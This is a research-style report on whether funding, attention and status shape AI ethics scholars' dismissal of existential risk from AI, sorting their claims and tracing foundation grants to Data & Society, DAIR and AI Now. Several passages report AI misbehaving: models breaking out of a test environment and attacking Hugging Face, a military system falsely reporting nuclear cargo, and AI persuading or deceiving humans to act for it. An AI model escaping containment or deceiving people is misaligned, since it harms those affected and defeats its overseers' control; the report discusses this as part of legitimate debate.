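# Funding, attention and status incentives on AI ethics scholars who dismiss existential risk

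## Who the critics are, what they reject and what counts as an incentive

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research on how artificial intelligence can harm people. Researchers in AI ethics study the effects of systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a machine's errors. Researchers in AI safety work on keeping very capable AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which the result is human extinction or something comparable.

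Some AI ethics scholars reject worries about existential risk from AI as unfounded, as a marketing story, or as a poor use of a government's time. Their opponents sometimes attribute this rejection to concern for grants, audiences and reputations, which everyone in the dispute has, and the scholars explain their opponents' warnings in much the same way. The value of such explanations depends on exactly what a critic denies. A scholar who thinks that AI cannot cause a catastrophe has different things to defend and gain than one who wants governments to deal with biased welfare software first.

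### Two fields and a public quarrel

AI ethics and AI safety developed separately, and the two groups have often had little contact. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace AI ethics to critical theory, machine ethics, research on whether algorithms treat people fairly, and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, though most of its current members belong to a more recent community that formed around existential risk.

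AI ethics scholars work mostly in universities and research institutes, and present at conferences such as FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Three of the best-known critics are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); and Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when the company forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). AI safety researchers also work in universities and nonprofits, but many work for the companies that build the most advanced models, a fact the critics emphasize.

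Outsiders and some insiders were slow to notice the split between AI ethics and AI safety. In November 2022 the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who had just gone on leave to do safety work at OpenAI, admitted that months earlier he had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing. He joked that he had since learned that the communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) and thinks the joke is exaggerated but too close to the truth.

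The dispute became public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Several AI ethics researchers objected that the signatories gave speculative dangers too much attention and ignored harm that the industry was already doing. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of the major AI companies signed it, but this did not reassure the critics. One signatory of the statements later cited them on the news programme Democracy Now! and called the situation "an urgent crisis".

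Häggström found that calls for the other field to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics rather than AI safety, though he had expected them from both. His finding deserves some caution because he places himself mostly on the safety side and is reporting an impression of the literature, not a count. It does fit the events of 2023, when the objections were responses to letters from the safety side.

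A second wave came in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX urged a slowdown in AI development, citing existential risk. At the end of the month, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Most of the critics' recent statements respond to either the calls for a slowdown or the standards.

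Many AI ethics scholars do not dismiss existential risk. Auditing a hiring algorithm for bias, for example, does not involve taking a position on extinction. Bristow and colleagues reject the idea of two camps altogether. They list questions that divide people within each field, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work and whether companies benefit when the public worries about extinction. They also find a good deal of agreement, above all that technology companies neglect responsibility and that governments should regulate them. Pringle (2023), in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’*, counted Gebru among the people calling for urgent regulation that spring.

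The sceptics also disagree with one another. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to fear extinction by 2030, but he also wrote of many real risks. Bender and Hanna reject the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, opens with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked the guests for their "P(doom)", their estimate of that probability. On KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Hanna says this is the wrong thing to ask while people use automated systems to choose targets in Gaza and to make fake pornography of real people.

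In this report, a critic is an AI ethics or critical-technology scholar at a university or research institute who rejects or plays down catastrophic risk. Journalists and investors often make the same points, but they have different funders and audiences, so their incentives differ.

### Four claims that critics make

Critics draw on four claims to explain why they reject talk of catastrophe. These claims tend to get mixed together in interviews, but they need to be separated because each must be judged on different evidence, and the reward for making each one falsely is different.

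**The capability claim** is that AI systems cannot cause a catastrophe on their own and will not be able to soon. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted by Häggström). Bender supports the claim by describing how language models work. She told KQED that a model represents which pieces of words tend to occur with which others in a mass of text. The model has only the form of words, but readers take in form and meaning together, so fluent output looks to them like understanding.

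Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", one that doesn't depend on whether a language model understands anything. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its effects to arrive over decades because institutions adopt technology slowly, and think people can keep control by fairly ordinary means.

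Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers pointed out in a 2023 essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials. A superintelligent system would presumably see that it needed people. Before it could do without them, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene. In partial reply, Häggström argues that an AI without robots could still get things done by persuading or deceiving humans. A lack of robots would therefore not be enough to make an AI safe, but his argument does not show that any particular system has the skill to persuade or deceive. The disagreement is about how persuasive, autonomous and strategic these systems are or will become.

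Bender's point about meaning settles less of that than it may seem to, because a program that can break into computers can do damage regardless of what it understands. The claim about capability also goes out of date fastest. Richards and colleagues described models that were easily fooled and sometimes failed at causal inference, and anyone repeating that description now has to check it against the models of late 2026.

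If the capability claim were false, a scholar would gain from making it mainly by protecting their reputation. Bender coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models in a paper she wrote with Gebru and others, and the phrase became famous. Anyone whose best-known idea concerns what a technology lacks could lose standing if the technology turns out to have it. Bender is in that position, but this isn't evidence about why she believes what she does.

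**The distraction claim** is that talk of catastrophe takes attention or resources away from present harms. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026), a journalist rather than a scholar, sets aside what the executives believe and holds that their warnings are in any case a convenient way to avoid the subject of data centres and military AI. The claim can therefore be true even if every warning is sincere and correct. Richards and colleagues give the reasoning behind it, which is that governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from each other about what to worry about. Whether AI ethics loses attention or resources this way is an empirical question, since a scare about extinction might also increase the total attention that AI receives.

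Scholars who claim that existential risk distracts from present harms have a very direct incentive to do so. If funders and officials believe the claim, some of their money and time should move to the scholars' own field, even if that field had lost nothing to the supposed distraction.

**The hype claim** is that AI companies promote stories of catastrophe to sell products or shape regulation. Bender said on KQED that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype". Saying that a system may kill everyone implies that it is very powerful. She says people who predict doom and people who predict utopia agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only about the ending. Hanna adds that they are often the same people. As an example, she said that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which humanity dies, works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024,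 the year before the scenario came out. Someone who left an AI company to warn about it is a poor example of how warnings sell that company's product. Bender and Hanna have kept to their position since. Their May podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), criticizes a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted.

The hype claim is about companies' motives, and a company can profit from a true warning, as a locksmith profits from real burglars. Even proof that executives talk about extinction for money would not settle whether extinction is a danger. Critics also have a stake, because a public career as a debunker depends on having claims to debunk. Such a career brings books, podcasts and invitations, and audiences who already distrust the technology industry are glad to hear that its warnings are cynical too.

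People with quite different stakes make the same claim. In a September 2026 television discussion, available from the public broadcaster TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar pointed out that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI, also accuses Anthropic of hyping its models by making gloomy predictions. An investor in technology has reason to want light regulation, whereas Gebru wants firm enforcement of existing law. Their agreement is not strong confirmation of the claim, because it is useful to both of them.

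**The priority claim** is the moral view that present harms to vulnerable people should take precedence over uncertain future harms. Richards and colleagues write that the foremost concern should be preventing suffering that "we know is possible" with existing technology or technology soon to come. Bristow and colleagues connect the difference between AI safety and AI ethics to ethical theory. Work in AI safety mainly expresses utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations. Work in AI ethics leans towards prioritarian or egalitarian values, which put the people with the heaviest burdens first. Someone could hold the priority claim and still put the chance of catastrophe fairly high. Scholars who make the claim gain regard among colleagues who share the value, and they risk little because no experiment can refute a ranking of moral claims.

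### "Less urgent" is not "false"

Readers often mistake the priority claim or the distraction claim for the capability claim. The title of the essay by Richards and colleagues encourages this mistake by calling the risk an illusion. But they write that extinction through a superintelligent rogue AI is "not an impossibility", though extremely unlikely, and they want some research on it to continue. They argue only that it should not be a global priority in line with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compare it to asteroid strikes, a real danger that governments spend little on preventing.

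The comparison also shows that a priority claim can depend on a capability claim. Whether to put a danger last depends partly on how unlikely it is, and "extremely unlikely" can describe very different probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of eight million lives, while a one-in-ten-million chance is an expected loss of 800. Richards and colleagues rightly object to arguments that treat extinction as an infinite loss, because any probability above zero would then outweigh every other concern. But eight billion is finite, so the size of the probability matters a great deal. They have other grounds for their ranking, for instance that speculation about a superintelligence's tactics gives regulators nothing concrete to do, but a reader who wants to test the ranking still needs to know what probability it assumes.

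If a safety researcher assumes that every scholar who says "bias first" thinks catastrophe is impossible, the researcher will overcount the deniers, because most of those scholars have not said that.

### Sorting one interview

Gebru's appearance on Democracy Now! on 1 October 2026, two days after the signing at the White House, is a good case to practise on. She had just won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel. The statements below come from the programme's summary, published with *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

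| Statement | Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The systems are "faulty, unreliable" | Capability, in a weak form | Error rates in real use |
| People discuss superintelligence "instead of" those faults | Distraction | Whether attention to faults fell as talk of catastrophe rose |
| Musk, Altman and Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" | Hype, to sell products | Whether warnings bring in customers or investors |
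| Executives lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing law; this is "regulatory capture" | Hype, to shape regulation | Lobbying records and the terms of the White House standards |
| Claims of existential risk are overblown | Capability, if she means that AI cannot do it | Her reasons for thinking so |

Most of these lines describe how companies behave. All but the last could be true even if catastrophic risk were high, and unreliable products, cynical executives and captured regulators would, if anything, increase the danger. The last line is the only denial of the risk, and its wording is the programme's, not Gebru's. The summary does not include the priority claim.

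She gave her reasons nine days later in an interview with The Paper, a Shanghai news site (澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, 2026). She argues that chatbots built on language models do not understand what they say, and that nothing companies have added since GPT-3 has changed the underlying mechanism. As evidence, she cites a case from the American press in which a military AI system wrongly reported that an ordinary merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. A patrol crew was preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered where the report came from.

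The case is good evidence that such systems invent things, but poor evidence against catastrophic risk, because Gebru herself says that if errors like this set off a war between two countries, everyone's life would be in danger. Richards and colleagues had made a similar point about nuclear weapons, arguing that flawed, not very intelligent systems are the more likely cause of mass death. Gebru rejects the idea of a godlike machine that turns on its makers, but she seems to fear a catastrophe caused by a stupid machine that somebody trusted, so it is wrong to count her among those who deny catastrophic risk altogether.

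Much the same applies to Gebru's account of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. She told 澎湃新闻 that researchers had trained the models to exploit weaknesses and then failed to isolate the test environment, so the models did what they were trained to do. She finds the story of a superpowerful AI on the loose absurd. She reasonably blames the staff, but by her explanation the models can still exploit weaknesses. When AI safety researchers worry about control, they have in mind a model that can exploit a gap whenever an engineer leaves one.

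She makes the priority claim in the same interview, when she complains that people now debate the rights of machines while humans still lack proper protection for theirs. She makes the capability claim most bluntly a month later, on a podcast with the journalist Gil Duran, where she says that "magical machine gods don't exist" (Duran, 2026, *The REAL danger of AI*).

One part of her hype claim is hard to test as she states it. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up existential risk in pursuit of stock market listings and defence contracts, and that they were now using the same risk as an excuse not to list. If a listing and a postponed listing both count as signs of hype, neither helps us judge whether the claim is true. In the Chinese interview she makes a more testable claim, that the companies were not ready to list and would have delayed anyway, which their accounts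 could confirm or refute.

### Incentive, selection, dismissal, accommodation

An incentive is a gain or loss of money, attention or standing that depends on what a scholar says, whether or not the scholar notices it. Few people decide to believe something to win a grant, but someone who meets approval each time they make a claim may come to make it more often and examine it less. An incentive can exist without influencing anyone, so showing influence requires separate evidence, such as a change of view that followed a change of funding.

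Selection happens when funders, employers and venues pick people who already hold a view, without changing anyone's mind. From outside it can look like bought opinion, because in both cases the institute pays a scholar who says what the institute likes. Dates help to distinguish the two. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk why he feared AI when climate change was the existential risk, and that he replied that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. In an interview before she spoke to Duran, Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, she was already mocking the idea of an AI that is a god if you build it correctly and a devil if you do not. If her memory of 2015 is right, her scepticism is older than DAIR, her book and her prize, so none of them can have caused it. They may have given her reasons to keep to it, and they certainly gave her a larger audience.

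Choosing guests for their views can badly mislead an audience without making anyone dishonest. A producer who wants a debunker invites one, so after ten such programmes a listener has heard ten critics and learned very little about what AI ethics scholars in general think.

Dismissal means saying that catastrophic risk is unreal, negligible, a marketing story or not worth policy attention. Whittaker's ghost story is an example. Accommodation means granting catastrophic risk some weight, or recasting one's own work as safety research. A scholar who once presented audits of police software as fairness research and now presents them as AI safety has accommodated. The change may be entirely justified, since Bristow and colleagues point out that bias is a matter of safety for the people whom such software misjudges. Richards and colleagues belong partly in each category, because they grant that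 extinction is possible and support some research on it but deny it a place among global priorities.

### Arguments and testimony

A critic's motive cannot refute their argument, because listeners can check the argument for themselves. Richards and colleagues say that AI depends on humans for chips and electricity. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, which would no doubt prefer a public that does not fear extinction. His salary has no bearing on the fact that people still run the chip factories, and anyone who doubts the conclusion has to show that the dependence will end sooner, or protect us less, than the essay suggests. Motive does matter when a critic offers only testimony. When Whittaker calls existential risk a ghost story and gives no reasons, she asks listeners to rely on her judgement, so it matters whether she would have said the same thing if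 the risk were real. The more likely that is, the weaker her statement is as evidence against the risk. If she would certainly have said it either way, it is no evidence at all, but that doesn't make the risk more likely.

The same test applies to people who warn of existential risk. In the discussion on TPT, Ramkumar noted that one of them had left his company and so did not necessarily have anything to gain from the regulations he wanted. That makes him somewhat more credible, though a warning can bring attention as well as money. Expertise matters as well as motive. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus distinguished what Coxon was in a position to know, including what people inside those companies think, from speculation outside his expertise.

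Gebru is much stricter. She told 澎湃新闻 that she gives no credence to anything said by people who come out of these companies, and that if they have something to show, they should publish it with data and code so other researchers can examine it. It is reasonable to ask for arguments in place of testimony, but dismissing all their testimony is too strict, since a former employee may be the only person able to say what a company does in private. The rule would also exclude most interviews with critics, including hers.

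Häggström, who writes from the safety side, says that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the case for it, and that when they do, their counterarguments fail. He therefore looks for psychological explanations. He is right to consider arguments before motives, but turning to motives is justified only to the extent that he has shown the arguments are bad. For that he offers, as a typical example, his own panel debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum. Richards and colleagues had published a long, explicit sceptical case the year before. They are AI researchers rather than ethicists, so strictly speaking they do not contradict him, but their work shows that anyone could have answered the sceptical case point by point without a theory of why its proponents held it.

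## Finding out who pays a critic and what the funder wants

A reader with only a critic's word to rely on may reasonably ask who pays the critic. For scholars at American research institutes, much of this information is publicly available in funder lists, audited accounts, tax returns and foundations' grant databases. Each source has gaps, so a reader usually needs more than one.

### Reading the records

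An institute's own funder list is the easiest place to start. Data & Society, a New York institute that studies the social effects of data and automation, lists its donors for every year from 2013 to 2024. The list gives names and grant periods but no amounts, so readers can't tell a foundation that paid for one workshop from one that pays several salaries. It also lists "Anonymous" in five of those years, and intermediaries such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from many private donors.

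Audited accounts show total income and often how much of it came from the largest donors, but they rarely include the donors' names.

Most American nonprofits file a return called Form 990 each year with the tax authority, the IRS. The news organisation ProPublica puts these returns online, and its *Data & Society Research Institute* page covers twelve years of the institute's revenue, spending, top salaries and board members. The public version of a charity's return leaves out donors' names, and organisations with an income under $50,000 file only a very brief notice.

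Board lists can still reveal ties. Data & Society's returns for 2015 to 2017 list John Palfrey as secretary, and he is now president of the MacArthur Foundation, one of the institute's steadiest funders. MacArthur made its first grants to the institute in 2014, years before he became president, so his presidency cannot explain how the funding began. But people who share an outlook do move between institutes and foundations, which is one way selection works.

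Private foundations have to publish their grants, so it is often easier to trace money starting from the funder than from the recipient. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* is a typical database. The foundation updates it weekly and refers readers to its tax return, Form 990-PF, for full details. One column names the fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money for a project with no legal status of its own. In a database without this column, a search for the project can miss most of its funding.

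All these records also come out late. Data & Society's auditors signed its accounts for the year to May 2025 on 13 April 2026, so at the end of 2026 the newest accounts cover a year that ended more than eighteen months ago.

### Three donors at Data & Society

According to Data & Society's *Financial Statements*, three donors gave about 64% of the institute's $6.61 million revenue in the year to May 2025. The year before, three donors gave about 46% of its $5.86 million revenue.

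The auditors did not name the three largest donors, but the MacArthur Foundation was probably one of them. Its *Data & Society Research Institute* page lists a three-year grant of $1.4 million from 2024. Data & Society counts an unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years, so the whole grant probably fell into either the year to May 2024 or the following year. If MacArthur was not among the three largest donors that year, each of them gave at least $1.4 million, or $4.2 million together. In the year to May 2024 the top three gave only about $2.7 million, so if the grant belongs to that year, MacArthur must have been one of them. In the following year they gave about $4.2 million, so MacArthur could have been outside the top three only if each of them gave about $1.4 million.

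The same accounting rule makes the 64% look more alarming than it is. A foundation that promises three years of support at once makes up a large share of revenue that year and none of it in the next two. Donations promised but not yet paid rose from $2.5 million to $4.9 million in the year to May 2025, so part of that year's revenue was for later years. ProPublica's figures show that revenue fell from $6.2 million in the year to May 2021 to $3.3 million the next year, when the institute ran a deficit of almost $2 million. Its wage bill for staff below the executive level still rose slightly, so the bad year for grants did not force it to cut staff straight away.

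The institute still depends on the three donors. Without them, its revenue in the latest year would have been about $2.4 million, while staff costs were $5.5 million. It held about $3.6 million in unrestricted funds, enough for six or seven months of spending. It could survive the loss of one large donor for a while, but probably not the loss of all three.

The donors are also less independent of one another than a long funder list suggests. In October 2025 the MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations launched Humanity AI, a joint programme with shared priorities. Seven of the ten (Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar, Packard and Siegel) are on Data & Society's funder list for 2023 or 2024. If those seven changed their AI priorities, the institute could lose several grants at once.

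Relying on a few donors can narrow what an institute studies without anyone dictating topics or conclusions. A director planning next year's research has salaries to cover and knows from past grants what the main donors are likely to fund. A researcher who wants to study how people might lose control of AI has to find a new donor first, and may drop the idea before writing a proposal, leaving no record of it.

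Some gifts come with a stated purpose. The table shows how much restricted money Data & Society held at the end of each year, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Purpose | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research capacity | $684,000 | $1,934,000 |
| Public Technology Leadership Collaborative (a network of scholars and officials) | $706,000 | $625,000 |
| Trustworthy infrastructures | $925,000 | $403,000 |
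| Fellowship | $100,000 | $323,000 |
| Labor | $617,000 | $233,000 |
| Health | $25,000 | $224,000 |
| Climate | $0 | $197,000 |
| Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab | $114,000 | $0 |
| Later years' operations | $1,272,000 | $2,470,000 |

These changes may not show what donors want. The figures are unspent balances, so the labour fund may have fallen only because the institute did the work and spent the money. The climate fund may have begun with a donor's wish or a researcher's proposal. Only about 16% of the 2025 total is for a named subject (trustworthy infrastructures, labour, health or climate), while more than two-thirds is for research capacity or running the institute in later years. But the institute used $3.1 million of purpose-restricted money during the year, equal to 46% of its spending, so donors' purposes affect much of what it does.

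### DAIR and AI Now

A search for a critic's funders can miss grants paid through another organization. DAIR, Gebru's institute, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and Open Society Foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Ford gave $2.1 million through DAIR's fiscal sponsor, a charity called Code for Science and Society. Two Ford Foundation entries, both titled *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, record $1 million in October 2021 and $1.1 million in August 2023. The Rockefeller Foundation (2021) also describes DAIR as a project of the sponsor. Anyone who looks for DAIR by name among Ford's grantees will find Ford Foundation's *General Support*, a $1.25 million grant from April 2025, and may conclude that Ford began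 funding DAIR only then.

While a project has a fiscal sponsor, its income appears in the sponsor's tax return, mixed with that of other projects, so DAIR's present budget is easier to estimate from grants. Ford's grant of $1.25 million covers 21 months from January 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's page *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists another $800,000 for 22 months. Together, the two grants provide about $1.15 million a year in general support, which DAIR can spend as it sees fit. The true budget is higher, since Ford's 2023 grant ran until September 2025 and Humanity AI gave DAIR $500,000 in May 2026.

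The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, became tax-exempt under its present legal name only in June 2025. Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a profile on a site that collates nonprofit records, has no Form 990 for it, so its funding, too, has to be judged from individual grants. The Ford Foundation approved two one-year grants in November 2025. *General support and project support for institutional strengthening* is worth $1,015,000, and *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* of concentrated power in the technology industry is worth $367,500. In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced $2 million to expand AI Now's work on national security, in *10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. Humanity AI added $500,000 in May, which brought foundation commitments to nearly $3.9 million in about seven months. Some of the grants may last several years,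 so this total isn't AI Now's annual income.

The AI Now Institute says that its funding generally supports broad goals and that donors do not earmark it for specific projects, but a grant for work on national security makes up just over half of the recent total. That grant is unlikely to encourage the institute to dismiss existential risk. National security includes military AI, and a grant to study it gives the institute a reason to describe how badly such systems could go wrong.

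### What the foundations ask for

Foundations publish their priorities, and they rarely mention catastrophic risk even indirectly. In November 2023 ten of them, among them Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Open Society, pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. The Ford Foundation announced five aims, which followed areas of need that Vice President Kamala Harris had identified:

- protecting democracy and rights
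- using AI for public benefit
- giving workers more power
- making AI systems and companies more transparent and accountable
- developing international rules

The ten foundations described existing harms as "significant and tangible" and listed threats to civil rights, workers' rights and national and international security. They also wanted to address existing harms and "emerging challenges" together. A project on catastrophic risk could fit under several of these aims. One aim groups transparency and accountability with interpretability, the study of how a model produces its output, which is a central subject in AI safety. But the examples under that aim concern bias, power disparities and monopoly, so a researcher drafting a proposal would infer that the foundations favor those topics.

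Two years later, Humanity AI pledged a larger sum, $500 million over five years. Six foundations belong to both groups. Humanity AI's five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Security seems the most likely to cover catastrophic risk, but the examples in MacArthur's announcement are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. The foundations want companies to meet "the highest standards to protect people", which could include protection from a catastrophe, though their examples concern consumer protection.

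Most of the $500 million will come from grants that each foundation makes itself in line with the shared priorities, as MacArthur did for AI Now. A smaller pooled fund makes grants in Humanity AI's name. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (May 2026) describes the fund's first grants. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society that will start with discussions in public libraries about how communities can direct AI. The fund set aside another $10 million for an open call. The $3 million equals almost half of Data & Society's revenue in the year to May 2025, but Data & Society may share it with its partner in the project, the Digital Public Library of America.

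Of the ten grantees, AI Now is to study AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and DAIR is to connect community researchers. But the Council on Foreign Relations, which gets the same amount to analyse "consequential AI issues", could spend it on catastrophic risk. So could the Partnership on AI, which brings researchers and campaigners together with the industry. None of the ten descriptions mentions extinction, loss of control or exaggerated fears.

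Siegel Family Endowment, one of the ten funders, comes closest to preferring a conclusion in *Who Controls AI?*. It complains that the people who build and profit from AI have portrayed it as inevitable, transformative and too complex for ordinary people to shape, and it wants Humanity AI to challenge that story. A scholar who holds the hype claim would be comfortable with this, since Bender and Hanna also object to treating AI as inevitable, while a scholar who expects AI to become enormously powerful might feel slightly out of place. However, people can reject inevitability and still think AI is dangerous. Those who signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause also thought that society could choose a different course.

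### The open call

Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call on 10 September with a deadline of 21 October, and had announced no winners by early December. The terms are already informative because they are more specific than the general priorities.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. The grants are for work led by the people AI affects most, such as teachers writing guidelines for schools and workers resisting surveillance. The call covers only three of the funder's five areas: education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. It leaves out democracy and also security, where catastrophic risk fitted best. It also excludes projects that consist mainly of research, so a professor trying to prove that superintelligence is impossible would have no advantage over one trying to prove that it is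 likely.

One of Humanity AI's funding conditions could indirectly encourage the dismissal of existential risk. Where a project relies on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open-weight and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Many AI safety researchers worry about releasing the weights of very capable models, because nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. An organisation that has built its work on open models could be harmed if governments act on that worry. This incentive is a side effect of Humanity AI's stated aim, which is to support technology that communities can control.

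### Selection, topics and conclusions

Funding could link a foundation's priorities to a critic's dismissal of existential risk in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. The foundation could fund people who already hold that view, draw researchers toward some topics and away from others, or reward one conclusion and punish another.

Selection has the best support. If it is the explanation, grantees should have held their views before the money arrived, and funders should say they chose them for work already under way. Gebru says her scepticism predates her institute, DAIR. The Rockefeller Foundation explained in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) that its grant of nearly $200,000 to DAIR supported the institute's efforts to document AI's harms to marginalised groups. When Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants on the Ford Foundation's website, it described every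 recipient as already able to shape the debate about AI. MacArthur's grant to AI Now was meant to "scale" its work on national security, which implies the work had already begun.

Still, these funders selected for an interest in inequality, rights and corporate power. Scholars with that interest may doubt catastrophic risk more often than others do. If so, the foundations will fund quite a few people who dismiss it, even without seeking them out. The Chronicle found a similar division by source of wealth in 2023. Foundations without technology money, such as Ford and MacArthur, tended to fund work on AI's harms to people now, while Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had funded groups concerned with extinction.

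There is reasonable evidence that funding affects topics as well. The clearest case dates from 2014, when MacArthur gave Data & Society $875,000 for work on privacy and trust to help put into practice "Connected Learning", an approach to education that had come out of the foundation's own grantmaking. The institute very probably wouldn't have chosen that subject in quite that form without the grant. Since then MacArthur has relied more on general support. Of the $4.76 million it has given the institute in all, $3.3 million came without a set topic. MacArthur also lists AI, national security and geopolitics among the subjects it wants to explore through its *Technology in the Public Interest* programme, which matches its grant to AI Now. It may have chosen the subject first and then found an institute, or heard about the subject from institutes such as AI Now, but in either case there is now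 more money for people who study it.

The grant descriptions and accounts contain no evidence that foundations put pressure on scholars' conclusions. Such evidence might be a funder's right to approve findings, a grant that depended on a particular result, or a scholar whose view changed soon after the funding did. Ford's and MacArthur's grants to DAIR are for general support, and DAIR would keep the money if it published a paper on the danger of rogue AI. But these documents would probably not show pressure even if it existed. They don't record a programme officer's lack of enthusiasm in an informal conversation, and a grantee who hopes for renewal may guess what the funder would like.

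The institutes have rules meant to prevent funders from influencing their work. AI Now takes no money from companies and says it does not let any funder dictate its research areas or influence its findings. DAIR, at its launch, described its independence as freedom from "Big Tech's pervasive influence", which covers companies but not foundations. Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* is more detailed. Since January 2020, the institute has checked each potential donor's ethics, other grants and conditions. It refuses gifts from donors whose identity it does not know, but lets donors it does know remain anonymous to the public. It publishes donations over $10,000, its tax returns and its audits.

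These rules protect against a donor who wants to buy a finding. They do much less to stop foundations from choosing institutes that share their outlook. Data & Society's policy may even strengthen this selection, because the institute requires donors to support and reflect its values. Without any pressure on researchers, selection can produce a group of researchers and funders who find the same questions interesting and seldom meet a colleague who works on human extinction.

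A critic with such funding is likely to know a lot about welfare software or warehouse work and to have spent little paid time on catastrophic risk. That is a reason to ask how closely the critic has studied catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that a funder wanted it dismissed. A cancer charity can fund no work on heart disease without wanting its researchers to dismiss it.

Ford and MacArthur grantees have a stronger incentive to claim that present harms deserve priority than to claim that AI won't become capable of causing extinction. They benefit when the foundations keep believing that present harms deserve the money, and they can argue for that without predicting what AI will be able to do. Finding out whether denying the risk also helps them win grants would require following an institute with this kind of funding whose researchers came to think extinction likely and said so. If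 the foundations kept renewing its grants while it continued its work on labour and rights, it would be hard to believe that they punish that conclusion. If they dropped it but kept similar institutes that had not changed their minds, that would be some evidence that they do.

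## Checking whether the two fields compete for the same money

A critic who persuades people that catastrophic risk is unreal might win money for AI ethics at the expense of AI safety, but only where the same donor, government or university is choosing between the two. Critics have reason to envy AI safety's budgets, which are much larger than their own and grew very quickly in 2026.

### What the funders of catastrophic-risk work give

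Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders and estimates how much each gives. Manifund, a platform where donors back projects in public, last updated the list on 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
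| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Moskovitz is also funding about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants.

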